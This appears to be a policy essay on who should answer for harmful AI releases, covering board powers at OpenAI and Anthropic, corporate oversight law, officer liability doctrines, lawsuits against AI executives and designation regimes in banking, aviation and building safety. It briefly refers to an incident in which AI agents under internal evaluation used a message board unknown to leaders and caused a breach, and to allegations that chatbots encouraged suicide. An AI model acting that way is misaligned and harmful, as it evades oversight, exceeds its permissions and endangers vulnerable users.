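OpenAI's directors had much more direct power in 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now. A non-profit board controlled the whole company, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. The board could remove the chief executive without anyone else's agreement. On 17 November, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman from that post, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

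Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered Altman a job. Altman was back four days after his removal. Only one of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

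The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and investors could leave and take most of the company's value with them. A board in that position can be forced to reverse its decision. The directors who intervened also suffered the consequences, which later directors at any AI company may remember when they consider doing the same. If Mowshowitz reads the S-1 correctly, Class E gives Anthropic's employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used informally.

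However, the episode is weaker evidence about a board's power over releases, because the board did not try to delay a model. The review that Stokel-Walker cites found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the removal. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might well accept a two-month delay, so a board may have more practical power over a single release than over the chief executive.

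A board also has to know that a release is coming. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have answered for the launch in any useful sense, though they might have had to explain why they had not arranged to hear about launches sooner.

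### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the change, and they used that power to set conditions.

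Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures, including halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or a designated alternative makes the ordinary decision, but the committee has what the previous section called a veto and can stop that decision without first removing anyone.

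Delaware's attorney general added a condition that the commercial company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A director who lets a risky launch go ahead to meet a revenue target would break that condition.

The committee's members are therefore better candidates for accountability than Anthropic's trustees. If they know that a model is dangerous and let its release go ahead, they have made a decision about that model. But their power covers releases, and it is unclear whether it also covers a model that the company only runs internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face breach.

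The committee may also lack independence, because many of the Foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board too. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

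The conditions may not last. Someone Fortune interviewed in June 2026 thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing. But OpenAI would have to persuade both attorneys general, who can also sue the Foundation if its directors neglect its mission. Sharma's list of who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement includes no public official with an equivalent role.

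### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaware law already requires directors to oversee their company. This duty applies to Anthropic and to OpenAI's commercial company, which are both Delaware corporations. It is named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid around $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors, and stockholders blamed the directors for not noticing. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about such problems. He also called the stockholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

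Stockholders can succeed by showing either that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the stockholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Poor judgement or ordinary carelessness is not enough, and most companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness.

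For years hardly any of these cases got far, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let *Marchand v. Barnhill* go ahead. The case concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products had killed three people through listeria. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The court reasoned that a company that makes only ice cream depends on its ice cream being safe, so the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor that.

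In the 2021 *Boeing* case, the court applied the same reasoning to aircraft after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. It found it plausible that Boeing's board had no committee or regular process for monitoring aircraft safety, and that after the first crash the board treated the matter mainly as a publicity problem. In both cases the court decided only whether the claims could proceed, and both cases settled.

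In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case against David Fairhurst, McDonald's former global head of human resources, over sexual harassment at the company. The court held that officers, like directors, must watch for warning signs and report them upwards, but usually only within their own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. It also held that stockholders must still prove bad faith. A safety officer who counts as an officer under Delaware law would probably have this duty for model safety, and would breach it by knowingly hiding a serious test result.

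A court would probably treat model safety at an AI developer much as it treated food safety at Blue Bell. Directors who never discussed dangerous capabilities could be held liable. But courts have been more willing to hold directors liable when a company broke the law than when it took a bad business risk. In 2009 a Delaware court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. A court may likewise treat a release that is dangerous but legal as a business risk.

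A stockholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the Hugging Face breach would probably lose, even if OpenAI ran its evaluations badly. Because OpenAI had a safety committee and a process for handling incidents, the stockholder would probably have to prove that directors knew of the warnings and chose to do nothing. The directors are unlikely to have known about the agents' message board, since even the leaders who handled the July outage did not.

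Any money from a successful claim would go to the company, not to the victims. Directors owe the duty to the company, on the theory that they are looking after a business in which other people have invested, so a stockholder who sues them does so on the company's behalf. In the Boeing case, the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing. The families of the people who died had to bring separate claims against the company.

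This arrangement spares directors the constant conflicting demands they would face if they owed a duty to everyone their company might affect, and injured outsiders can usually sue the company. But a company can lose no more than it has, so if a model could cause damage many times greater than its developer's value, directors who think only about the company's losses will take too little care.

### What public benefit status adds

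Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The people affected clearly include anyone harmed by a model.

Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. That threshold is easy to meet at a company of Anthropic's size, and is a tiny fraction of what an outside stockholder needs to enforce the trust agreement. Winning would be much harder, because a court must accept an informed decision by directors without a conflict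 of interest unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

The status is therefore more useful to a director who wants to block or delay a release. If the board delays a model for three months and misses its revenue target, stockholders will struggle to argue that the directors gave away their money, because the law requires directors to consider more than money. Directors of ordinary companies also have considerable freedom to delay a model, though they may feel less sure of it. The status adds little legal risk for a director who wrongly approves a release.

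### Whether trustees should answer for a release

One could still argue that Anthropic's trustees should answer for a disastrous release, because they had the power to replace most of the board. Dennis Thompson holds that a person can be responsible for failing to act, and that ignorance is a poor excuse when errors of that kind were likely. The trustees are also among the few people in the structure with nothing to gain from a launch. Anthropic's design relies on them to step in if the chief executive becomes reckless and the board goes along. If they were excused, the people with the most power over the board would never have to explain how they used it.

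The reply is that trustees have power over appointments but not over releases. They elect the directors, who supervise the chief executive. The chief executive and the safety officer decide on releases together, using evidence that other people prepared. Even if a careful trustee chooses a careful director, a bad release can still happen. Blaming the trustee would be like blaming a health minister for a botched operation because the minister appoints the hospital's directors. The minister could not have stopped the surgeon and probably did not know about the patient.

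I find the reply convincing for a single release, but the trustees should still answer for some of what leads up to one. The same minister should answer for leaving the hospital without a medical director for a year. Anthropic's trustees left a board seat vacant from May until at least October 2026, while the company was preparing to go public and the chief executive could break ties. They may have had good reasons, such as a long search for the right person, but only they could make that decision, so they should explain it. They should also answer if they keep re-electing directors who ignore a pattern of risky launches.

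Directors have more to answer for, since they can order a delay and their decisions help determine whether the company can afford one. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask the chief financial officer to estimate the effects of a 90-day delay, including ongoing computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the chief executive has very little real power to refuse the release. The directors who approved those commitments would share responsibility for the launch, even if they never voted on it.

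## Legal tests that make an individual liable after harm

Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, so a person harmed by an AI model can't sue them for breaching it. To win against an individual, the injured person has to show that the harm was partly that individual's own wrong, and a prosecutor has to prove much the same to convict them of a crime. The three main tests courts use are whether the individual took part in the wrong, whether a manager agreed to the company's offence or let it happen through neglect, and whether the individual had the power to prevent it.

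### Taking part in the wrong

An officer who commits, directs or authorises a wrong is personally liable for it, even if the officer was acting for the company. The claimant has to connect the officer to the harmful decision, and a job title isn't enough to do that.

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court set out when a director can be personally liable for harm. After a burglary, a woman put up lights outside her home in a housing complex. The board of the owners' association told her to stop using them, and an intruder attacked her on the night she switched them off. The court allowed her to sue the directors personally. It held that a claimant must show that the director either authorised, directed or took part in the wrong, or knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to act. The claimant must also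 show that a sensible person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

The claimant still has to prove ordinary negligence. As Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, this requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, was careless, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates, usually physical injury or damage to property. The claimant must show that each of these is more likely than not.

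Carelessness may be the hardest of these to prove against an AI executive. Courts normally ask what a reasonable person in the job would have done, and an executive is not excused because everyone else in the industry was equally careless. But Choi thinks the "customary care" standard, which courts apply to doctors, is arguably a better fit for AI while experts disagree about good practice. Under that standard, a safety officer who ran the same tests as other developers would usually not be liable, even if the tests were poor.

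Choi argues that a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls should foresee the general kind of harm, if not the details. Choi therefore finds it unpersuasive for an executive to argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did.

The best evidence is usually a record of the person making the decision, such as a signed approval or a message in which they move a launch forward against a tester's advice. The test therefore covers a chief executive who orders an early launch, and it probably covers Anthropic's two approvers for the decisions they sign. It also covers a head of testing who hides a bad result and an engineer who switches off a monitor. But claimants have little reason to sue engineers when they can sue the employer.

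Most directors and all of Anthropic's trustees would usually avoid liability, since they rarely take part in a release. A chief executive who never heard of the danger would also avoid liability, unless the claimant could show that the executive should have known about it.

### Consent, connivance or neglect

In Britain, section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 can make managers personally liable when their company commits a safety offence. A prosecutor must prove that the company broke the safety rules, that the defendant was a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, and that the offence happened with the defendant's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

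Managers consent if they know what the company is doing and agree to it. They connive if they know and ignore it. In *R v P Ltd* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a manager can be guilty of neglect without knowing the facts, if the circumstances should have prompted them to ask. This is close to Dennis Thompson's view that ignorance excuses people only when it isn't negligent.

"Manager" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Francis Boal, an assistant general manager at the London bookshop Foyles, was in charge while the general manager was on holiday. Inspectors found serious fire risks, and prosecutors charged him under a fire safety law with similar wording. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions. It reasoned that Parliament had meant to punish the people who decide a company's policy, not everyone who runs part of it from day to day.

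At an AI developer, the directors and the chief executive would clearly be senior enough. A safety officer who can refuse a release, as Anthropic's can, probably would be too. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June would not be, nor would a tester. Anthropic's trustees aren't officers of the company, so the rule probably wouldn't cover them.

To prove neglect, a prosecutor would look for job descriptions, risk assessments and earlier warnings, which help show what the defendant was supposed to control and what should have worried them. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords noted that neglect is easier to infer when the risk arose in an area under the officer's direction. A chief executive who had put someone else in charge of evaluations would therefore be harder to convict than the person who ran them, if that person was senior enough to count as an officer.

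Nobody can be guilty under section 37 unless the company has committed an offence. The Act requires employers to protect the public as well as their workers from risks to health and safety, as far as is reasonably practicable. If an AI system physically injured someone in Britain, a prosecutor could perhaps rely on that duty, though no one seems to have tried this against an AI developer. The duty would not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which did not endanger anyone's health.

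### Power to prevent

In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further and allows courts to convict a manager who had the power to prevent a violation, even if the manager neither took part in it nor knew about it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), but a 1943 case about medicines established the doctrine.

Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded, which broke the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, who received 60 days' probation and a $500 fine on each of three counts. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that people can't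 protect themselves from dangerous drugs, so Congress could place the burden on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The court declined to define which employees stood in such a relation and left that to juries.

John Park ran a much larger business, as president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and the FDA wrote to him again. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents had still got into some of the food.

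Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing. But he admitted that the system wasn't working perfectly and that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

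The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors must prove that a violation occurred and that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, but the officer failed to do so. They do not have to prove that the officer knew about the violation. The Philadelphia letter was useful evidence that Park had reason to doubt he could rely on the people handling sanitation, because they were almost the same in both cities.

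An officer can argue in defence that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, since the Act does not require what is objectively impossible. The officer must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power. Park's lawyers never asked the judge to explain this defence to the jury, and it might not have worked. The court observed that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

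Jack and Peter DeCoster were sentenced to prison, unlike Dotterweich and Park. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Tests of its hens and buildings had come back positive for salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, in April 2009. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas, and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

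The DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors acknowledged finding nobody at the company who knew at the time that the eggs contained salmonella. The DeCosters admitted that they had enough authority to detect the problem and stop the sales. The judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the prison sentences by two votes to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

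If the doctrine applied to AI developers, a chief executive who never heard of a warning could still be guilty, because they could have set up a system that brought warnings to them. A safety officer with a real veto and the executive in charge of evaluations would also be at risk. A prosecutor would want the safety framework, records of who delegated what to whom, and reports of any similar past incidents.

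The "powerless" defence would protect advisers who can't stop a release, and Anthropic's trustees in most cases. It would be less useful to members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who can halt one. Its effect on junior staff is less clear. The people on call on 27 June could have stopped the evaluation, and the Supreme Court has never clearly said how junior an employee must be to avoid liability. In *Dotterweich* it trusted "the good sense of prosecutors", along with judges and juries, to spare people who shouldn't be held liable.

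### Whether the doctrine covers AI models

Prosecutors can use the doctrine only under particular statutes. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the best known, and the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act both list "any responsible corporate officer" among the people whom prosecutors can charge. None of these statutes covers AI models in general, but the food and drug law does cover medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. The head of a company that sells an AI diagnostic tool could face prosecution if the tool didn't comply with the Act. The head of a company that makes a general chatbot probably could not, as long as the company didn't market it for medical use.

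For an officer to be liable, the company must also have committed a violation. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who studies AI liability, argues in Tech Policy Press that no criminal offence squarely fits the Hugging Face breach. A human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. If Slabe is right and OpenAI committed no offence, its officers can't be guilty of failing to prevent one, whatever power they had. Several pending bills would create new offences.

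### The objection that it punishes people without fault

Critics of the doctrine say it punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Judge Arlen Beam argued this in his dissent in the DeCoster case. His reasons were that the company was large, salmonella is common on egg farms, the federal egg-testing rule took effect only in July 2010, and nobody knew the eggs were dangerous. In his view, the DeCosters were going to prison for "almost wholly nonculpable conduct", which the Constitution forbids. Business groups had made a similar argument in a 2015 brief. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*, they acknowledged that the Supreme Court had allowed fines in such cases but objected to prison.

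The other two judges replied that the DeCosters were answering for their own failures, not their employees'. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents. They were negligent because they knew about the positive results and did too little. Judge Raymond Gruender added that he read *Park* as always requiring negligence.

The Eighth Circuit also quoted a 1943 decision about another company president who had shipped bad eggs, in which the court said that requiring proof of knowledge could make the law almost impossible to enforce. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the final bill left out that limit.

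This is a good reply on the DeCosters' facts, but it does not fully answer the objection. The main opinion in their case also held that a guilty state of mind is not part of the offence, so it is unclear whether a jury must find negligence before convicting. The DeCosters had agreed to let the judge find the relevant facts on the balance of probabilities, a much lower standard than a jury would use. Justice Potter Stewart raised a similar worry in his dissent in *Park*. He accepted negligence as the standard but thought the trial judge had in effect told the jury to find Park guilty if it concluded that he was guilty.

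The objection is stronger for AI than for food. Food companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse, but AI developers do not know how to rule out dangerous behaviour in a highly capable model. An officer could take every reasonable step and still preside over a violation. Choi makes a related argument about civil cases, that strict liability is supposed to make companies act on what they know about preventing harm, but only penalises them if they don't know how to prevent it at a reasonable cost.

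A statute could avoid much of this difficulty by applying the doctrine only to precautions that developers already know how to take. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning and did not run them on the evaluations that led to the breach. It would be fair to expect a senior officer to make sure that someone had switched them on. Prison would be easier to defend if the statute also required a jury to find negligence first.

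### Tsetis's proposal

Giorgos Tsetis, who supports personal liability for AI leaders, has worked under the food and drug law himself as co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls that his legal responsibility for the products kept him awake at night, and he thinks that was a good thing. He writes that a safety checklist lists what a company should test, but personal exposure makes a leader worry about what isn't on the list. His own exposure also made him want to hear about problems early. He argues that AI leaders stand to make billions from risky decisions, while any fine falls on the company and is small compared with its value.

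Tsetis discloses that he invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. His argument may still serve his own interests, because he believes accountability helped Nutrafol win customers' trust and could do the same for AI companies, which would presumably make his shares more valuable.

Tsetis proposes a narrower rule than the one that applied to him. US law treats supplements as a kind of food, so prosecutors could have charged him over contamination he knew nothing about. For AI, he wants consequences when leaders know a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. Most of these grounds require knowledge. A chief executive who overruled a warning would be liable, but one who had never arranged to receive warnings might not be. *Park* is most useful against executives who never arranged to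 receive warnings. Tsetis takes no position on whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

His evidence is mainly his own experience at one company, which is a weak basis for predicting how the heads of AI developers would behave. He also exaggerates when he writes that AI executives make dangerous decisions "without personal legal jeopardy". By October 2026, Sam Altman was a defendant in several lawsuits over deaths, and the founders of another AI company had settled one.

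### Lawsuits against named executives

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the platform's chatbots. In a memorandum filed later in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), her lawyers called it the first wrongful death suit in the country against an AI company.

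In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that the two men had developed the technology at Google, left when Google would not release it because of safety concerns, and then launched it themselves although they knew the risks. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims against the companies go ahead. The founders disputed the court's jurisdiction over them, which is a separate question from whether they did anything wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the founders were personally liable.

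Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April, and they allege that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that Altman directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and that in 2024 he "knowingly accelerated GPT-4o's public launch while deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". Adam used GPT-4o. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

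These allegations closely follow the test of personal participation. The family has to connect Altman's decision to Adam's death, though it doesn't have to show that he worked on the model himself. To make that connection, it probably has to prove that he ordered the early launch, that this shortened testing, and that fuller testing would have led to safeguards that protected Adam. Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about self-harm, five days before the launch and again in February 2025. Those changes may be more directly connected to Adam's death than the launch date, but Altman would be personally liable for them only if he approved them or should have stepped in.

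The Raines also sued up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. Their lawyers describe the employees as executives, managers and engineers who cut the testing short or overrode advice to delay, and say they will add the names when they learn them. Suing unnamed people is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, because an outsider may have good reason to think that someone overrode a warning but be unable to tell who it was. Scott Winters sued the same combination of people in July 2026, in Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026).

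No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations against Altman, if true, would make him personally liable. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case with eleven others over their objection, and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. By 1 December the group had 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They were still before the San Francisco court, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

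A federal judge has refused to dismiss another case against Altman, on different grounds. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI and Altman argued that the case should not go ahead because the family was already suing them in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled on the overlap between the two lawsuits, not on Altman's conduct.

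Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking to hold Altman personally liable (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Uthmeier alleges that Altman "personally directed" the design, safety policies and deployment of ChatGPT as people used it in Florida. The Raines' lawyers used almost the same wording. In September, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

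Before suing, Uthmeier had widened an investigation of OpenAI to look at possible criminal charges. To convict Altman as well as the company, a prosecutor would have to find an offence that fits and prove beyond reasonable doubt that he played a part in it, not just that he was in charge.

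## Naming an accountable person in advance: banking, aviation, buildings and online services

When the Raines sued OpenAI, their lawyers left blanks for the names of up to ten employees because they could not tell from outside who had cut the safety testing short. Some industries have rules that settle part of that question through designation, which means naming in advance the person who will answer for a stated area of risk.

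The timing matters because once a model has caused harm, everyone who worked on it has a reason to say that somebody else was in charge, and the company's records may support several of these claims. Before a launch, executives can divide up the work more honestly, and anyone given a duty without the power to carry it out can ask for that power or turn down the post.

Naming someone in advance also gives that person a reason to look for problems. If OpenAI had named an executive in early 2026 to answer for monitoring models during internal tests, that executive would have had a strong reason to ask which tests the monitoring tools did not cover. After the breach, investigators would have known whom to question first.

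A designated person is not automatically at fault. Investigators still have to establish what went wrong and whether the person did what could fairly be expected of them, and other people may also be to blame. A company might choose someone mainly because they are convenient to blame, so it matters a lot who can hold the post and what powers they have.

### How Britain designates senior bankers

Britain's financial sector has one of the most detailed systems for naming accountable people in advance, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

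The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. As the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) recounts, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime began for banks in March 2016, and by the end of 2019 it covered insurers and most other financial firms.

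The regulators designate certain posts as senior management functions. These include the chief executive and the heads of finance and operations, along with some part-time roles such as the chair of the board's risk committee. Before someone takes up one of these posts, the firm must judge them honest, competent and financially sound, and a regulator must approve them. A firm can fill an unexpected gap for up to 12 weeks without approval.

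Some duties come with the post. The head of operations, for example, is responsible for the firm's internal operations and technology. The regulators also publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as outsourcing, whistleblowing and the firm's culture, and the firm must give each one to a senior manager. Two people can sometimes share a responsibility, for instance during a handover, but each then normally answers for all of it, so neither can say that a failure fell in the other's half.

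Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for, and the firm draws up a responsibilities map covering its whole management. Suppose a bank buys software that decides on loans, and the software wrongly turns down thousands of people. A regulator can use the map to find which senior manager answers for lending and which for outsourcing, then check their statements to see where one job ends and the other begins. The map also makes it easier to notice, before anything goes wrong, if nobody answers for testing the software.

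The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Nearly all staff must also follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators. Senior managers have extra rules. For example, when they delegate a task, they must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and oversee that person's work.

### Who has to prove reasonable steps

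Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where that happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The regulator can then fine the manager, criticise them publicly or restrict what they do, but breaching this duty does not carry a prison sentence. The regulator can also ban the manager from the industry if it finds them unfit to work in it.

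Like the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, this attaches liability to a position. The main difference is that a manager who took reasonable steps is not penalized, even if they had the power to prevent the violation. When the PRA judges what was reasonable, it may consider the firm's size and complexity, and how well the manager arranged and monitored any delegation.

Parliament originally planned a harsher rule. Under a 2013 Act, if a bank broke the rules, the senior manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The parliamentary commission had recommended reversing the burden of proof in this way because regulators had found it hard to build cases against senior bankers.

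The Treasury announced in October 2015, five months before the regime began, that it would drop the reversal of the burden of proof. It was planning to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms and argued that the reversal would be disproportionate for them. A 2016 Act put the burden on the regulators. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime, but some members of Parliament saw it as a concession to the banks.

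Bailey was probably right about managers who keep good records. The burden of proof matters more when the records are thin. A head of operations who said she had questioned her staff closely about a new system, but had no written record of it, would probably have lost under the 2013 plan. Now the regulator would probably lose, unless it could find a witness or an email that contradicted her.

AI developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own tests, which is a good reason to make their executives prove what they did. British law already requires something similar of employers, who must prove in a health and safety prosecution that they took every reasonably practicable precaution. But an individual has more at stake, and an honest executive who kept poor notes could lose their career. A compromise, borrowing from the "powerless" defence in the *Park* case, would require the executive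 to produce some evidence of the steps they took. The regulator would then have to prove that those steps were inadequate.

### What reasonable steps meant at TSB

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved the accounts of its roughly 5.2 million customers to a new computer system. The system failed, many customers could not use their accounts, and TSB did not get back to normal until December. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

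In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. TSB had relied on another company in its group to build and run the system, and that company relied on many suppliers. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed this arrangement properly. In particular, he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the company was ready. The PRA fined him under the conduct rule for senior managers rather than the duty of responsibility, but both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps.

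The case is relevant to AI because it also concerned the launch of a complicated system. Abarca's job included checking other people's claims that the system was ready, and he answered for how he did that. He could be held responsible without having known that the system would fail. If an AI safety officer accepted a team's assurance that the safeguards worked, without asking how the team had tested them, a regulator could make a similar case against the officer.

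In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They did not need a responsibilities map to attribute the misconduct to him, because he had done it himself. Naming a responsible person in advance is more useful when the complaint is about a failure to act, because an omission is hard to attribute until we know whose job it was.

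### Aviation's accountable manager

An airline in Britain or the European Union must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. The American rules on safety management are more explicit. They require an "accountable executive" who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff required for them, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety.

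The condition about money limits whom the company can choose. A head of safety who has to ask the chief executive for more mechanics cannot hold the post, even if they know a great deal about aircraft. Under European guidance, the accountable manager of a maintenance company is normally the chief executive. If the company chooses someone else, the regulator will want to know that this person has direct access to the chief executive and a large enough budget.

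The accountable manager doesn't need to be the company's best engineer. Airlines also nominate managers for areas such as flight operations, crew training and aircraft maintenance. These managers need relevant expertise and report to the accountable manager. If one of them says that a plane needs a repair, the accountable manager cannot reply that the company has no money, because finding the money is the accountable manager's job. The regulator's main sanction is against the company, which can lose its permission to fly.

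An AI developer that followed the aviation model would probably have to name its chief executive as the accountable person, because a safety officer can have the power to veto releases but not to hire more testers or pay for a three-month delay. In aviation, that officer would be a nominated manager, who answers for the quality of the safety work but not for whether the company can pay for it.

### Accountable persons for high-rise buildings

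After the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022. For occupied residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, the Act makes someone an "accountable person" if they own the common parts, such as the stairs and outside walls, or have a legal duty to repair them. Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of the structure failing, and take all reasonable steps to control them.

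Ownership and leases, rather than an appointment, determine who is accountable for a building, so it is hard for an owner to pass the role to a junior employee. The owner can pay a managing agent to do the work but is still responsible for it. If a building has several accountable persons, one of them is the principal accountable person, who registers the building and prepares a report on its safety. If it is unclear which of them has that role, a tribunal can decide.

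An accountable person under the Building Safety Act is often a company, despite the name. Individual officers can then be liable under the Act only if the company's offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect, as under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. The government had planned to require a building safety manager for each building, but dropped the requirement in 2022, partly because residents would have had to pay for it.

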